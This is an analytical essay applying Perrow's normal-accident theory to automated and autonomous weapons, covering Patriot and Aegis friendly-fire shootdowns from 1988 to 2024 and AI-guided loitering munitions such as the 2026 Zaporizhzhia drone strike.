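Unlike a missile, an armed patrol sets out before anyone has decided to attack, so the decision to fire must come while it is out. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green make this point about uncrewed aircraft and vessels with nuclear weapons. Leaders who sent them on patrol would in effect hand over the decision to start a nuclear war to radio links and onboard software. The reasoning also applies to conventional weapons. A mistaken shot during a war can kill the wrong people, but in a tense peacetime it could also start a war, and the last human decision would have been to send out the patrol.

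Engineers can program a vehicle to return home if it loses contact, but this does not guarantee control. An American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran in 2011, and Iran obtained its technology. Cutting the radio link would block some routes for hackers, but nobody could then recall the vehicle.

A weapon's long travel time provides slack only if someone can use that time to intervene. Russia's reported nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait at its reported top speed. If its operators could not recall it, the torpedo would keep travelling toward its target while leaders negotiated an end to the war.

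The United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the promise does not cover conventional patrols. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz sees "some risk" in automating early warning and potentially a "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional autonomy. Competition may increase that risk. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) discusses the possibility that fighting may become too fast for humans to react, which would make a person who must approve each shot a liability.

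### Whether machines would hold fire

Autonomous weapons might also make a crisis safer. An uncrewed ship has no lives to protect and can follow a rule to let the other side fire first, whereas a frightened crew may shoot to save itself. Horowitz notes that tired, angry or undertrained people make deadly mistakes in war and that algorithms might do better. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think before responding to a warning.

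During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy used depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Three officers on board voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov's vote against was enough to stop it. A machine that required a message from Moscow before firing would also have held fire. But one programmed to return fire might have launched the torpedo, because it would have had no way to detect that the depth charges were meant only to make the submarine surface.

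Petrov's decision in 1983 is harder to reconcile with a preference for fixed rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that the satellite had passed its checks and that procedure required him to report an attack. A machine following procedure would have reported one. Machines also lack the variety of judgement that helped on B-59, where one officer could overrule the others. Scharre warns that weapons with the same flaw may all fail at once.

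Automation has made airliners safer, but airlines have long experience of ordinary flights. No comparable record exists for weapons in a crisis, and good performance in peacetime could mislead leaders about how a system will behave on alert. Horowitz concludes that the evidence is too thin to say whether AI will make nuclear crises more or less stable. For conventional patrols, the rule for when to fire probably matters more than whether a person or a machine applies it. An autonomous ship that is forbidden to fire first, and that its operators can recall, could be more loosely coupled than a ship with a frightened crew. But in a crisis, its commanders may be tempted to change the rule so that it can shoot sooner.

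## Automatic engagement in air and missile defence: Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a ground radar and missile launchers, and Aegis is the combat system on many US Navy warships. Both can track and fire at aircraft and missiles with little human involvement. They have been in use since the 1980s, so unlike the autonomous ships in the blockade scenario, they have an accident record. Between them they have shot down an airliner and at least three friendly military aircraft.

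### The firing sequence and the crew's part in it

An air-defence system fires in six steps. Its radar detects an object. A computer builds a track, a numbered record of the object's position, height and speed. It then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The system then performs an identification friend or foe (IFF) check by sending a radio query, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers. A missing answer doesn't prove the aircraft is hostile, because the equipment at either end may have failed. Finally, the system assigns a launcher to the target and fires.

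The mode determines how much of this the crew does.

| Mode | What the crew does | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Identifies the target, picks a weapon and fires, using the radar as an aid | Nothing happens |
| Semi-automatic | Checks the computer's classification and authorises the shot | The system holds fire |
| Automatic | Watches, and can stop the engagement | The system fires |

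Patriot has only the last two modes. In either one, the crew can still abort a missile in flight.

The computer's classification of an object also determines how long the crew has to decide whether to fire. The crew can usually take several minutes to identify a friendly jet. If the computer labels the same jet a missile heading for the battery, they may have one minute. A classification error can therefore tighten coupling even though the jet is flying no faster.

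### Patriot's borrowed automatic mode

*Patriot Wars* (2017) is the engineering psychologist John Hawley's account of more than 35 years of work with Patriot, much of it for the US Army Research Laboratory. One of the contractor's engineers told him that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, and once authorised to start, its computer ran most of the battle automatically. Hawley considers that reasonable, because people would have accepted very high risks in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to confuse.

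Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use the mode. Crews did use it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile takes too many steps in too little time for people to take part. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the army came home confident in the system. Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

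Safeguard and Patriot in automatic mode have similar engagement logic and are about equally tightly coupled on Perrow's checklist. Patriot belongs further to the right on the chart (medium confidence) because it has many more aircraft, radars and friendly units around it to interact with.

### The Tornado and the F-16, March 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado fighter-bomber, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which would have been heading for the battery's own radar, and the IFF check had failed to identify it as friendly. The rules allowed a battery to fire in self-defence, so the battery's crew did not need permission from higher command. A British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* found that they had about one minute to decide.

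Both weaknesses were already known. Testers had seen Patriot mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the army had neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training. The IFF equipment had also performed poorly in exercises. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2005 that it was still puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody was hurt. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots had learned to fear the airspace they covered. The battery's faulty identification of aircraft had therefore changed how pilots behaved towards it, which Perrow would call a feedback loop. An analyst who examined only the battery's equipment would miss this loop.

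### The F/A-18, April 2003

About a week later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18C. This accident took several steps:

1. After the Tornado incident, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look at each target.
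2. Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft. Their pulses interfered and produced a ghost track, which looked like a ballistic missile but matched no real object.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted them to prepare to fire.
4. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired immediately. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot in the rush.
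5. As the missile neared the predicted meeting point, it switched on its own seeker. It found no ballistic missile there, but it did find the F/A-18.

Without the standby rule, the battery would probably have fired at the ghost track sooner, so the rule did not cause the accident. But it let the director believe that a human would still decide whether to fire, when the last human decision had just been made. Perrow's warning about added safety measures applies here, because whether an order to get ready was also an order to fire now depended on two separate settings, the launcher's state and the engagement mode.

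An army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley disagrees and attributes the recommendation to hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18, and he says the crews in both shootdowns did what the army had trained them to do.

The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then forbade batteries to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This loosened the coupling considerably, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The rule was never tested because no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

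### How often Patriot fired at friendly aircraft

Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents in 11 engagements, and *Machine Failing* counts three in 12. The extra one is the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery was the target and never fired. Both counts include nine other engagements, so they probably describe the same events. Two in 11, or 18 per cent, better measures how often a Patriot launch was a mistake, while three in 12, or 25 per cent, better measures how often the battery's identification problems led someone to shoot at their own side. Hawley calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", although by his own account the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

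Either share is high partly because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered the missiles. The Defense Science Board task force counted about 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties, or flights by single aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Many of them never came near a battery, so the risk to an aircraft that did was higher. A system that almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile can still make several such mistakes in a short war, and if real missiles are rare, those mistakes will be a large share of its shots.

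### Hawley on operators' trust

In 2004 the general in charge of the army's air-defence centre asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of work. Automation takes away their routine tasks but leaves them to watch for rare errors. They lose practice, stop making checks because the system is usually right, and take longer to understand the situation when they suddenly have to intervene.

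The army had made this worse by telling crews to trust the system without question and by reducing their training and experience after 1991. The remaining training focused on set drills rather than difficult cases. US policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley reports that nobody defined the term clearly and that in practice it could mean little more than having someone at the console. He argues that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

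If he is right, a battery's mode setting is a poor guide to how tightly coupled it is. Semi-automatic mode provides slack only if the crew would sometimes refuse to fire. A crew that always approves the computer's choice adds only a few seconds of delay, so two batteries with identical equipment and settings could be at different heights on the chart.

Hawley would keep automatic modes. Trusting them too little is also dangerous, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking every target. After 2003 the army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But training did not become much longer, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

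His account is partly about how he was proved right, and some of it rests on private conversations. But he made his criticisms in the 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns, which strengthens his account.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. An airliner, Iran Air flight 655, appeared on its radar. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and within four minutes decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

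The official inquiry found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data. The airliner was climbing, as a passenger plane would after take-off, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

The first comes from the naval officer Kristen Ann Dotterway, who reconstructed how the ship's computer handled track numbers. The *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner 4474, while another American ship, the *Sides*, was tracking it as 4131. Aegis may have automatically switched to 4131. The number 4474 then went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When someone on the *Vincennes* asked for an update on 4474, the computer would have given correct data for the Navy aircraft, which was losing height, instead of data for the airliner.

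The second, simpler explanation is that the crew may have read the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out during a battle by comparing altitudes from different moments. The official inquiry put more weight on stress and on the crew's expectation of an Iranian attack. Later studies blamed information overload and awkward displays.

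People decided to fire, so Aegis was not acting as an autonomous weapon that day. But if Dotterway is right, an automatic process several steps earlier had made the wrong aircraft's data look like the right one's. Human approval at the last step can't correct that kind of error.

### The Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American aircraft while operating in the Red Sea with the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, whose aircraft were attacking the Houthi movement in Yemen. The *Gettysburg* commanded the carrier group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and its crew had not helped to plan that day's strikes.

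Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the night of 21 December, drawing on the Navy's 152-page investigation. The carrier launched its strikes at around 5 p.m. Greenwich time. From about six until just after nine, the ship lost Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the group, a decision that surprised the captain of the cruiser *Gettysburg*. Later, as aircraft returned to the carrier, observers on the cruiser believed that all of them had landed. Their system listed two that were still in the air as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

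At 11.25 p.m. the *Gettysburg* fired at the first of these, an F/A-18F Super Hornet on its way to land, which the ship's crew had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. The pilot and weapons officer watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. Within about a minute the ship fired a second missile at another jet. That jet's crew considered ejecting too, but the pilot accelerated, and the missile burned out and passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

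Several safeguards had been weak or absent that night, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes:

- The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly in several different ways. The people on watch did not know that it was not working.
- The ship had restricted its main radar while a helicopter landed on deck, until shortly before it fired.
- An airborne radar aircraft overhead, which might have given a second view, had radar trouble of its own.
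- The crew gave pilots information that conflicted with what the carrier told them.

The investigators held the captain responsible because the information available to him, taken together, did not justify firing. They also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning colleagues challenging a doubtful decision. A Navy official nevertheless told reporters that the IFF problem was in the Aegis software and affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident.

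As on the *Vincennes*, a captain made the decision. The computer's main contribution was again to present a harmless aircraft as an urgent threat.

### Kuwait, 2026

A larger case of friendly fire occurred during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, but it may not have involved automatic engagement. The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March, local time, and all six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

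Early rumours pointed to a ground-based system. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported, citing three people familiar with the first findings, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15Es. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, TWZ considered this plausible given the damage to one aircraft, but could not confirm it. Janes, a defence intelligence company, called the claim uncorroborated. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated it as fact, but the Congressional Research Service report it described (2026) says only that the losses were due to friendly fire.

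If the newspaper was right, a human pilot made the mistake three times. The incident would then be an ordinary failure of identification in crowded airspace, and a warning against blaming automation for every such failure. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* drew a broader lesson about AI soon after the event, before any inquiry had established the cause.

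### Patriot and Aegis on the fourteen marks

The table applies Perrow's checklist to both systems as their crews used them in these incidents.

| Mark | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Present: radars near one another produced a false track | Present: a helicopter landing restricted the radar |
| Common-mode connections | Present: one classification drives the display, the deadline and the shot | Present: the same IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet |
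| Interconnected subsystems | Present: a launcher's status could trigger an automatic shot | Present: ships share and renumber tracks |
| Limited substitutions | Partly: few operators stay long enough to become expert | Partly: the *Gettysburg*'s team could not make up for the captain's poor grasp of events |
| Feedback loops | Partly: radar lock-ons led a pilot to attack a battery | Little evidence in these cases |
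| Multiple, interacting controls | Present: launcher status and firing mode combined | Partly: the computer may have changed a track number while the crew was using it |
| Indirect information | Present: crews see symbols on a screen | Present: crews had to work out whether an aircraft was climbing |
| Limited understanding | Present: a director did not foresee the effect of "ready" | Present: people on watch did not know IFF had failed |
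| No delays | Present in automatic mode: the crew may have a minute or less | Mostly present: four minutes in 1988 |
| Fixed sequences | Present: each step uses the result of the one before | Present, for the same reason |
| One method | Present against ballistic missiles; partly against aircraft, which crews can identify in other ways | Partly: radar, IFF, Link 16 and radio can each identify a friend |
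| Little slack | Present | Present, especially with several threats at once |
| Only designed-in buffers | Mostly: standby status and the abort command | Mostly: a cease-fire order, though one pilot escaped by accelerating |
| Only designed-in substitutions | Present: crews had no replacement for faulty IFF | Mostly: other sensors can help, but several were degraded in 2024 |

In automatic mode against ballistic missiles, Patriot belongs in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant (high confidence on coupling, medium on complexity). In semi-automatic mode against aircraft, its coupling is looser, perhaps near the middle of the axis (medium confidence), provided that the crew actually checks the targets. Under the Air Force's rule of April 2003, its coupling would be looser still.

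Aegis belongs on the right side of the chart (high confidence), because two thoroughly investigated accidents 36 years apart both involved connections the crew could not see. It belongs in the upper half for coupling, below Patriot in automatic mode (medium confidence). In both accidents, people had at least some time to decide and more than one way to check, so the accidents are weak evidence about a ship set to fire automatically.

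### Known faults and unforeseen combinations

These placements suggest that system accidents will happen, but they don't establish that the accidents above were system accidents. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that most of the causes of the 1988 and 2003 accidents were known or easily foreseeable. Ding traces them to the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which officials fix the requirements first and contractors then design, build and test in that order. Its users see the software mainly at the end, when changing the basic design costs too much.

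Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which manufactured Aegis, had served on ships with similar equipment in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued that the Aegis display should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but his managers refused to add this. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Government auditors also found that crews in Aegis tests could guess roughly when and from where a simulated attack would come. The auditors published this three weeks after the *Vincennes* shootdown, but they had finished their interviews months before it, so hindsight cannot explain their criticism. The Navy's 153-page report on the shootdown never mentions RCA.

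In Ding's clearest case, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. The cause was a software timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to leave the system running for so long. Ding points out that although the system was complex and tightly coupled, the failure had a known cause and an available fix. In Perrow's terms, it was a component failure accident.

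Ding thinks the F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best, because the ghost tracks would have been hard to discover during development. Ghost tracks played no part in the other two incidents of 2003. Applying Perrow's definitions to all six cases gives a mixed result.

| Incident | Known or foreseeable | Hard to foresee | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Timing error, with a correction ready | Very little | Component failure accident |
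| Tornado, 2003 | Poor IFF; aircraft classified as anti-radiation missiles | Very little | Component failure accident |
| F-16, 2003 | Frequent lock-ons to friendly aircraft | Perhaps the pilot's response | Component failure accident |
| F/A-18, 2003 | General weaknesses of automatic mode | Ghost track, standby rule and "ready" order together | System accident |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Displays that were hard to read | The reuse of a track number, if it happened | Disputed |
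| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Repeated IFF and Link 16 failures; little joint training | Several safeguards weak at the same time | Mixed |

The *Gettysburg* incident happened after Ding finished his article, so it is a useful check on his argument. The fleet-wide software fault supports his argument, but the findings on training and backup fit high reliability theory just as well. The coincidence of a radar restriction, a failing IFF system and a faulty radar aircraft resembles Perrow's account of Three Mile Island.

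Perrow has a partial answer to Ding. A fault can be well known while its combination with other faults is not, as with the relief valve at Three Mile Island. But this defence is too easy if it covers every accident with more than one cause. In the Tornado case, the two known faults caused the shootdown in a way that anyone who had read the test reports could have predicted. Hawley, who calls the 2003 shootdowns normal accidents, also says that specialists can predict the kinds of error such systems will produce, though not when or how often.

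Ding accepts that his explanation can work together with Perrow's, since poor software development may be what makes a system so complex and tightly coupled. His evidence is limited to American cases. Involving crews earlier would probably have caught the missing altitude indicator and the IFF faults, and might have made both systems somewhat less complex, moving them left on Perrow's chart. It would do much less to reduce coupling, because the speed of an incoming ballistic missile limits the time to respond, and better software can't extend it.

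## Loitering munitions that search for their own targets

A loitering munition is a single-use armed drone that flies over an area while it or its operator looks for a target. A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, but the crew that launches a loitering munition may have no further contact with it. Its place on Perrow's chart therefore depends heavily on what people choose before launch: the search area, the time aloft, the category of target, whether there is a recall link, and how many munitions fly together.

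### Four weapons that could share one seeker

Scharre shows how much such settings matter by comparing four weapons that hunt enemy radars and could all use the same seeker and targeting software.

The HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, flies for about four and a half minutes. Its seeker has a narrow field of view, so whoever fires it has to aim at a known or likely radar and can consider whether that radar stands near homes. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can fly for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar when it finds one. Its operator needs only a rough idea of where enemy radars may be, so they have to judge the risk to civilians across a whole region.

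The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry missiles and return to base. One sends a controller the details of each radar it finds and waits for approval. The other fires without approval and might patrol for 8 to 24 hours.

Suppose all four have the same fault and mistake some friendly or civilian radars for enemy ones. A HARM can hit the wrong radar only if one lies within its seeker's narrow view during the short time the seeker is active. A Harpy has far longer to come across one, though it can destroy only one. The controller of the first drone can reject the target or end the mission after one mistake, but the second drone can keep firing until it runs out of missiles.

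Scharre gives no probabilities, but simple arithmetic shows how quickly the differences grow. The expected number of wrong matches is the rate at which lookalike radars appear per unit area, multiplied by the area and the time. The figures below are invented and assume that in every 100 square kilometres a lookalike radar switches on once every ten hours on average, that the weapon always finds it, and that these events are independent. They also assume no real enemy radars, four missiles per drone, and a controller who wrongly approves one lookalike in ten.

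| Weapon | Area searched | Time | Wrong matches expected | Chance of at least one wrong strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 100 sq km | 4.5 minutes | 0.0075 | Under 1% |
| Harpy, small area | 100 sq km | 2.5 hours | 0.25 | 22% |
| Harpy, large area | 1,000 sq km | 2.5 hours | 2.5 | 92% |
| Drone that waits for approval | 1,000 sq km | 8 hours | 8, of which 0.8 approved | 55% |
| Drone that fires without approval | 1,000 sq km | 8 hours | 8 | Over 99% |

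Because it flies longer, the Harpy has 33 times the HARM's exposure to wrong targets, and a search area ten times as large raises that to 333 times. The last drone would have a 96 per cent chance of firing all four missiles at the wrong radars, whereas the controller of its counterpart could stop after the first bad strike.

Real enemy radars in the area would lower the chance of a wrong strike. If they appeared as often as the lookalikes, a Harpy searching the large area would be about equally likely to meet either first, and the chance would fall from 92 to about 50 per cent. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by choosing an area with many real targets and few lookalikes, as well as by shortening the flight.

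### Possible damage and coupling

None of these figures measures coupling. A Harpy that searches for five hours has twice as many chances to make a mistake as one that searches for two and a half, but the time to stop each mistake once the seeker has locked on is no shorter. According to Scharre, the damage depends on factors including the hazard of the task, the time before anyone corrects a failure, and the weapon's reach, ammunition and speed of attack. The time available for correction is a matter of coupling, while warhead, ammunition and reach mostly affect catastrophic potential.

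As with Russia's Poseidon torpedo, a long flight provides slack only if the weapon has a recall link. Without one, extra time aloft only gives a munition longer to find friendly troops who have moved into the search area. Scharre notes that operators may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air. He also relays Borrie's point that a weapon that behaves wrongly and ignores commands can disrupt operations before it hits anything, because friendly forces have to avoid it as they would a minefield.

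Armies have a practical reason to remove the radio link between a drone and its operator. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russian and Ukrainian forces jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. Without the link, a drone is more likely to arrive, and the enemy can't use the link to find the operator. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which resists jamming and keeps the operator in contact.

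Both armies also use "last-mile" guidance, in which an operator picks a target and software steers the drone to it after the link fails. Such a drone may have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that searches for its own target. The two differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice of target, so an analyst can't place either on Perrow's chart by looking at the hardware.

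The target category affects complexity more than coupling. A seeker that responds to certain radar signals can mistake fairly few things for a target. A camera with software trained on images may mistake many more, and the reasons for its errors are harder to trace.

### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front line. They were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft that resemble model aeroplanes, and none was transmitting radio signals. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a *New York Times* article, reports that operators had programmed one of them to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, software was to choose the exact target from categories it had learned to recognise, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment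 building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

The first official account differed slightly. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reports that, according to the regional administration, a drone had hit the station grounds and damaged cars there, with two people dead and nine wounded so far. Both versions may be roughly right, since The Insider describes the building as near the station, but they show that the point of impact was uncertain at first.

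Investigators found that the drones used against the city carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that sell from $249. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, investigators recovered modules from this attack and from test drones that had landed intact. The modules had no encryption, so specialists could read the terrain images that kept the drones on course and the code that specified which objects to attack.

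Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. Reporters photographed the modules in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that those drones had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the *Times* article. The evidence about that drone comes from officials and experts on one side of the war. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

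A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a preprogrammed route. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the *Times* report, raises this possibility but argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. The chip is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the same module compared the camera's view with stored images of the terrain, which takes computing power whether or not the software also picks a target.

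The target categories in the code are better evidence. Because the antenna was missing, no operator could have made the final choice during the flight, so the categories make it likely that software was meant to make it. They don't show what the software recognised in the last seconds, or whether it had found a target before the drone hit the wall.

How autonomous this attack was is also debatable. People chose the petrol station, so the drone may have searched little more than a forecourt, a tiny area compared with a Harpy's. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one whose user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The drone fits that definition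 if the target was a propane tank, but if the target was the station, it was closer to a guided missile that picks its own aiming point. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that the deaths would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* summarises an analysis in which she also says that Russian technology of this kind is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation.

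### Bakhmut and the Swedish demonstration

A reported Ukrainian test in 2024 gave the software a wider choice of targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that ten drones struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by autonomous drones. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets. He said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

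Kokhanovskyy sells drones and has an interest in making them sound effective. But if his description is literally true, the choice of search area is the only safeguard. The drones would attack every person or vehicle they found there, so whoever draws the boundary has to be sure that no civilian, prisoner or friendly soldier is inside it, and that none will enter before the drones arrive. That may have been a reasonable assumption in Bakhmut, which was on an active front, but it is much less reasonable at a petrol station in a city.

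*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target using a map that a person had drawn. The map restricted the choice before take-off, as the boundary near Bakhmut did. The organisers of a demonstration can also clear the ground and keep a pilot ready to take over, which restores the slack that the Zaporizhzhia drones lacked. A successful demonstration under those conditions is therefore weak evidence of how the same software would perform in combat, where jamming could cut off the pilot and moving civilians could make the map wrong.

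Ukraine has also tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said it attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. Here too, the choice of targets may explain the absence of civilian deaths as much as the software does.

### Where one munition and a salvo belong

No published chart includes these weapons, so the following placements apply Perrow's checklist to them.

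A single Harpy is a fairly linear system. It searches, finds a matching signal and dives, so a wrong match predictably leads to a wrong strike. Its complexity comes mainly from the variety of emitters in the search area and from the crew having no information after launch. It is tightly coupled because the sequence is fixed, no one can improvise a substitute, and the only buffers are limits programmed beforehand. That puts it near the top left of the chart, closer to Perrow's dam than to a nuclear plant.

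Trained image recognition moves a munition to the right on Perrow's chart, towards complex interactions, because nobody fully understands which objects it will match. Opponents can add to this complexity. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. If the sheeting works, a drone may miss the tank and fly towards something else that resembles one. The defence then helps determine what the drone hits, and the weapon's designers can't test this feedback loop in advance.

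Launching several munitions with the same software adds a common-mode connection. Suppose each of six drones has a 10 per cent chance of picking a wrong target. If their errors are independent, the chance that all six go wrong is one in a million. If every error comes from a condition that fools all six at once, such as an unusual shadow, the chance is 10 per cent. The average number of errors is 0.6 in both cases, so testers could not detect the difference from the average error rate alone.

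Slack also depends on the timing of the launches. Even if nobody can recall a drone in flight, a crew that sends one drone and looks at the result before sending another has plenty of slack between attacks, while a crew that sends six at once has none. The Zaporizhzhia drones came in waves, and Antena 3 notes that Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can record strikes. The attack drones' operators could therefore have paused between waves, but not within one.

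| Weapon and settings | Interactions | Coupling after launch | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM aimed at a known radar | Linear | Tight | High |
| One Harpy without a recall link | Linear, but closer to the middle | Tight | High on coupling, medium on interactions |
| One camera-guided munition without a link | Near the middle | Tight | High on coupling, low on interactions |
| Patrol drone that waits for approval | Near the middle | Loose, if the controller really checks | Medium |
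| Patrol drone that fires without approval | Right of the middle | Tight | Low, because it is hypothetical |
| Salvo of camera-guided munitions without a link | Right of the middle | Tight | High on coupling, low on interactions |

The HARM and the Harpy are at about the same height on the chart, even though the Harpy is far more likely to find a wrong target. The salvo's position is based on the assumption that its drones operate independently, and coordination would add connections between them.

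### What kind of failure killed three people

Much of the attack seems to have gone as planned. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. A same-day report from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026), says that Russian forces had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning.

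Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators selected a category of object rather than a victim. That is a serious problem for a prosecutor who has to prove intent. The deaths were still predictable, because anyone who sends explosives to a city petrol station can expect to kill people there, whether or not the drone finds the tank. They also fall outside Perrow's definition of a system accident, which requires that people try hard to play safe, because testing an experimental weapon on a city petrol station is the opposite.

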